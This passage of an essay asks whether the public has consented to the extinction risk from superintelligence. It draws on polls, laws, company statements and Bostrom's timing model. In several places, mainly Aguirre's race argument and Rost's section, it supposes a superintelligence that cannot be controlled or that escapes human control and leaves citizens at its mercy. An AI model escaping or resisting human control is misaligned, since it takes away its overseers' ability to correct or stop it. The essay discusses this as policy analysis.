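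People do not need a mandate to object when somebody endangers them. A defender of the companies could reply that nobody elected the signatories either, and that 133,000 people are less than 0.002 per cent of humanity, but this would matter only if the signatories were claiming to permit something on everyone's behalf.

### What the builders say

At an Axios event in September 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. Torres reports that he sees a 25 per cent chance that the technology might kill everyone, but Amodei's words could also cover disasters that most people survive. According to Truthdig, Elon Musk puts the chance of everyone dying at 20 per cent, while Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, says only that the risk is "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible.

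Researchers outside the companies also disagree. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, reports that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. That would mean 820 million expected deaths, ten times as many as in the 60 per cent case. But the law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden point out in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that most experts who warn about extinction say the risk is unclear and therefore cannot be dismissed, not that extinction is likely.

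People can consent to a risk even when its size is unknown. A patient can agree to an experimental operation if the surgeon first tells her that nobody knows how dangerous it is, but her agreement covers only her own operation. To inform voters honestly, a ballot paper on superintelligence would have to include the range of informed people's estimates of the existential risk, from almost nothing to 1 in 4 or higher.

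Some critics think the companies benefit from talking about extinction. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that such talk makes AI companies look like indispensable intermediaries between civilization and the thing that might destroy it. Such talk also draws attention away from people whom existing systems harm, such as warehouse workers whose movements algorithms control. This is a good reason to be suspicious of a company that cites the danger as grounds for trusting it with the technology, but it does not show that the danger is small.

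In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and two colleagues wrote that people around the world should democratically decide on the limits and default behaviour of AI systems, but admitted that they did not yet know how to design a process for this. They also thought that stopping superintelligence would be difficult and risky. So they offered the public a say in how the systems behave, while treating the decision to build them as more or less settled. Hansson's objection to informed consent applies here, because the public would receive a nearly finished proposal.

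### What governments have decided

The American election of 2024 may be the closest thing to an electoral mandate for the risk from advanced AI. The Republican platform promised to repeal President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, and Donald Trump revoked it after he won. But according to Druzin and colleagues, the order mainly dealt with matters such as fraud, disinformation, cybersecurity and jobs, so even voters who had compared the two parties' AI policies were not voting on whether to accept a risk of extinction. They also had many other reasons for choosing a president. About 77 million people, just under 1 per cent of the world's population, voted for Trump.

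The European Union has gone furthest in legislating. In March 2024 its elected parliament passed the AI Act by 523 votes to 46. The Act bans some uses of AI and requires that people be able to switch off certain systems, but Druzin and colleagues say that it does not directly address the risk of extinction. Aguirre adds that it would not stop anyone from developing a dangerous system, especially in the United States. A code of practice that the European Commission published in 2025 comes closer to addressing the risk of extinction, because it lists loss of human control among the risks that makers of the most advanced models should assess. But the code lets each company propose its own criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. This gives a weaker mandate than delegating the decision to an agency would, because the company creating the danger makes the first judgement.

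The European Parliament could have rejected the AI Act, but AI companies would then have carried on without its safeguards. A parliament that votes on regulation is choosing between more and less protection, so a yes vote does not mean that its members accept whatever danger remains.

American states have had the same kind of choice. California's legislature passed a bill about catastrophic harm from advanced AI in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder law that requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars' worth of damage. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers the most advanced models, takes effect in January 2027. In 2025, Illinois banned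 AI from providing therapy, which can protect patients in the state, but no Illinois law can protect them from a catastrophe that begins in California.

The agreements of September 2026 involved far fewer people. On 29 September, according to the Associated Press, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence, which provides for internal controls and outside auditors. Trump was the only signatory who held elected office. The accord is voluntary, so any of the companies could have refused to sign it, but members of the public had no way to refuse the risk. The signatories promised to manage that risk, but nobody asked them to decide whether the world should bear it.

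A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks about advanced AI and to set up a channel for dealing with incidents, Reuters reported. The two countries have about a fifth of the world's people, most of whom live in China and cannot vote their government out. The talks could still do a great deal of good. The two governments could agree on a limit without a mandate from the rest of the world, as with the treaty against atmospheric nuclear tests, because they need nobody's permission to stop endangering everyone. But they could not consent to the risk on behalf of other countries, such as Peru.

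The Associated Press also reported that Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council on 23 September. The Council can impose binding obligations on every member state, so it is one of the few bodies that could in principle refuse superintelligence for the whole world. But it has only 15 members, and the United States and China can each veto its decisions. A briefing also only informs people. A patient whose surgeon explains an operation to her has not consented until she says yes, and the surgeon must be prepared for her to say no.

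At least one legislative chamber has discussed whether to refuse the risk. Rost notes that Britain's House of Lords, whose members are unelected, debated a moratorium on superintelligence in early 2026.

### What people tell pollsters

The Future of Life Institute released a poll of about 2,000 American adults along with its statement. Only 5 per cent supported the current situation, which the institute described as unregulated development. Seventy-three per cent supported robust regulation, and 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

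Max Tegmark, the institute's president, summarized this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because the 95 per cent who did not support unregulated development include people who are unsure and people who want fast development with a few rules. Aguirre went further, saying that the developers had never asked humanity whether this was acceptable, and that "We did". But the poll covered only one country, with about 4 per cent of the world's people. Hardin quotes both remarks in the announcement.

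Concern about AI varies between countries. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. Half of Americans were more concerned, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans. In the median country the figure was 34 per cent, and the most common answer was a mixture of concern and excitement. The question was about daily life, so someone who dislikes chatbots and someone who fears extinction would both have chosen "more concerned".

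In January 2025, YouGov asked 2,344 British adults a more relevant question in a poll for the campaign group ControlAI, and 60 per cent favoured a ban on developing smarter-than-human AI. That majority was about as large as the one in the 60 per cent case, but it was on the refusers' side.

Torres thinks the public would probably vote to end the whole enterprise. The British result gives this some support, but most of the article's evidence doesn't address how people would vote. For example, Torres cites a Glassdoor survey in which the share of American employees with a favourable opinion of AI fell from 81 per cent in 2019 to 43 per cent, but employees may resent a badly designed program at work and still want AI to cure cancer.

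None of these results measures how large a chance of extinction people would accept. Someone who wants superintelligence to be "safe" may mean that the danger should be below 1 in a million, or may be satisfied with 1 in 100. Pollsters would learn more if they stated the expected benefits and asked respondents at which of several levels of risk they would stop the project. They should also ask how respondents would feel if the majority overruled them.

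Even a perfect poll would not authorize anything. The 2,000 respondents answer for themselves. Sampling lets us estimate what other people would have said, but those people have not given permission. Respondents also know that their answers do not start or stop a project, so they have little reason to think hard, and saying no does not protect them. If a hospital survey found that 90 per cent of patients approved of appendix operations, surgeons would still need the next patient's consent.

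Polls are better at refuting a claim of consent than at supporting one. If a government says that its people have agreed to superintelligence, a good survey finding that most of them oppose it gives strong reason to doubt the claim. A survey finding majority support would still leave a minority who haven't agreed.

### The case for going ahead without a vote

Defenders of the companies can point out that elected governments know about the warnings and have chosen not to stop development. Newsom's veto was a decision by an elected governor, and voters can remove politicians whose AI policy they dislike. Banning superintelligence would also be a decision made for everyone, so it is hard to see why the people who want a ban should get their way by default.

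The absence of a ban shows that development is legal, and that a citizen who wants to stop it should first try to persuade her fellow citizens. But it doesn't show that governments have approved the risk, and not all of them have been willing to leave AI unregulated. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a larger bill. Even a clear decision by Congress to permit superintelligence would apply only to Americans.

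In October 2025 Altman said that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had 800 million weekly users, about a tenth of humanity. Most of them use it voluntarily, which is some evidence against Torres's claim that the public does not want AI. But a student who uses a chatbot to check her French has not agreed to the risks of a much more powerful system that the company may build with the money it earns. Giving up the chatbot would not protect her from those risks either, so using it, like staying in a country, cannot show that she accepts them.

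Another argument for going ahead is that a rival may build superintelligence anyway. American companies and officials often cite China, and Druzin and colleagues say that strong Chinese models such as DeepSeek's have intensified the competition. Whether this argument could justify a government in going first depends on how likely the rival is to go ahead and how much more dangerous its version would be.

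Aguirre thinks the argument also fails on its own terms, because being first would not end the race. Whoever came first would have to stop every other country from building its own superintelligence, and a nuclear-armed rival that saw this coming might attack. They would also have to control their own superintelligence, which he thinks is impossible. He compares a person commanding a superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors. If he is right, nobody can win the race, and governments that understood this would have a selfish reason to stop. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union reduced their arsenals after realizing that neither could win a nuclear war. People who expect superintelligence to be controllable will find this less persuasive, and they may still fear that an authoritarian government would control it.

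### The people who die during a delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence, has made the strongest argument against waiting. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence might find cures for ageing and most diseases. He thinks building it should be compared to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, not to Russian roulette, because the patient will also die if she does nothing.

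His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they lived. At about 0.07 per cent a year, that gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately, it increases average life expectancy when

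(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33 per cent. The limit also differs from person to person, and the table uses the same formula to show the highest risk at which people of different ages would gain in expectation.

| Years left without superintelligence | Success gives 1,400 years | Success adds 20 years |
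|---|---|---|
| 60 | 95.7 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 40 | 97.1 per cent | 33.3 per cent |
| 5 | 99.6 per cent | 80 per cent |

With the smaller benefit, a 50 per cent risk would be a good bet for the oldest group and a terrible one for the youngest. Even when everyone gains, the formula shows only that a gamble would lengthen lives on average, not that anyone is entitled to take it with other people's lives.

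Bostrom finds that companies should sometimes delay a launch even after the risk falls below 97 per cent. In his second model, safety research reduces the danger over time, but people go on dying during the wait. If the initial risk is low, it is usually best to launch at once. If the risk is higher, the best delay is typically a few years, and seldom more than ten. The best delay is short when safety progress is very fast, because the danger soon falls, and also when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. If the risk is extremely high and research hardly reduces it, it is best never to launch. Giving less weight to future years, at a discount rate of 3 per cent, makes the best delay longer.

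The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, has proposed a longer delay, until 2040, by slowing research on superintelligence, making laboratories more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries (Axios' *First look*, 2026). If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030 and immediately prevent nearly all deaths, then at 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million more people would die during the extra ten years. If the risk of extinction in 2030 were 10 per cent, the delay would have to reduce it to below about 2.4 per cent to save more lives than were lost by waiting. If superintelligence prevented only half of all deaths, reducing the risk to about 6 per cent would be enough. Anyone who thinks that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one should accept an even smaller reduction.

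Bostrom's numbers count only people who already exist. Including everyone who might live later would greatly strengthen the case for waiting. The forum essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* objects that effects in the very distant future are too uncertain to justify enormous sacrifices now, and that hardly anyone accepts such reasoning about housing, medicine or war. That is a reasonable reply to someone who would let millions die for the sake of people living a million years from now, but it does not answer someone who refuses the risk because she is worried about her own life over the next ten years.

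Comparing the gamble on AI to an operation helps in judging whether it is wise, but does not show that the companies have consent. A heart patient signs her own consent form. Advanced AI would put 8.2 billion people at risk at once, and the companies building it stand to make a great deal of money. Some people would refuse the risk even if, according to the model, they would gain from it. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls the argument for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. Being told that the risk would raise his life expectancy would not mean he had agreed to it, just as a Jehovah's Witness does not agree to a blood transfusion by being told that it would help her.

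The treaty's drafters acknowledge that a halt would also have drawbacks. It would give up useful AI capabilities, end the United States' technological lead, and create some opportunities for authoritarian governments, though they think fewer than the present course does. A dying patient whom those capabilities might have helped could fairly object that she did not consent to the treaty either.

### A duty to regulate

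Druzin and colleagues argue that governments are not free to leave the matter alone. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious and irreversible harm. This is a general principle of international law.
2. The right to life requires states to protect people against threats to their lives, as well as not to kill them.
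3. AI might cause human extinction, although nobody can say how likely this is.
4. So states already have a legal duty to regulate AI in order to reduce that risk.

The first step is the most doubtful, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still disagree about what the principle requires. The third may seem too easy to establish, since almost anything might conceivably cause extinction, and a vague fear was not enough in the collider case. But AI is a better case for precaution than the collider was, because CERN's physicists said that their machine was safe, whereas the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind have signed a statement treating extinction from AI as a risk to take seriously.

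If the argument works, a government cannot present its inaction as permission from the people it represents, because the inaction violates their rights. A referendum would not fix this either if human rights limit what a majority may do. But a duty to regulate is weaker than a duty to prohibit. A state could set strict licensing rules, reduce the risk as far as it could, and then approve an AI system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, so someone would still have to decide whether that risk was low enough.

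An electorate that authorized the risk could later vote to withdraw its permission, but the vote might have no effect. Rost argues that theories of legitimate government all assume that citizens can roughly understand and judge those who govern them. He considers a superintelligence with limited powers of government, and finds that citizens could neither follow its reasons nor effectively contest its actions. Even if it treated them well, they would be at its mercy. His paper is about an AI that people have deliberately put in office, but a system that had escaped human control would be at least as hard to remove.

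That makes the timing of any vote important. Bostrom prefers to move quickly until companies have the capability and then pause briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. He proposes the pause for safety work, but it would also be a chance to hold a vote, perhaps the last one while refusal could still protect people. Refusing would be hard by then, because companies would have spent hundreds of billions of dollars and their investors would be waiting for returns. Rivals might also be about to deploy the same technology, a pressure Austria did not face when it refused a finished nuclear reactor.
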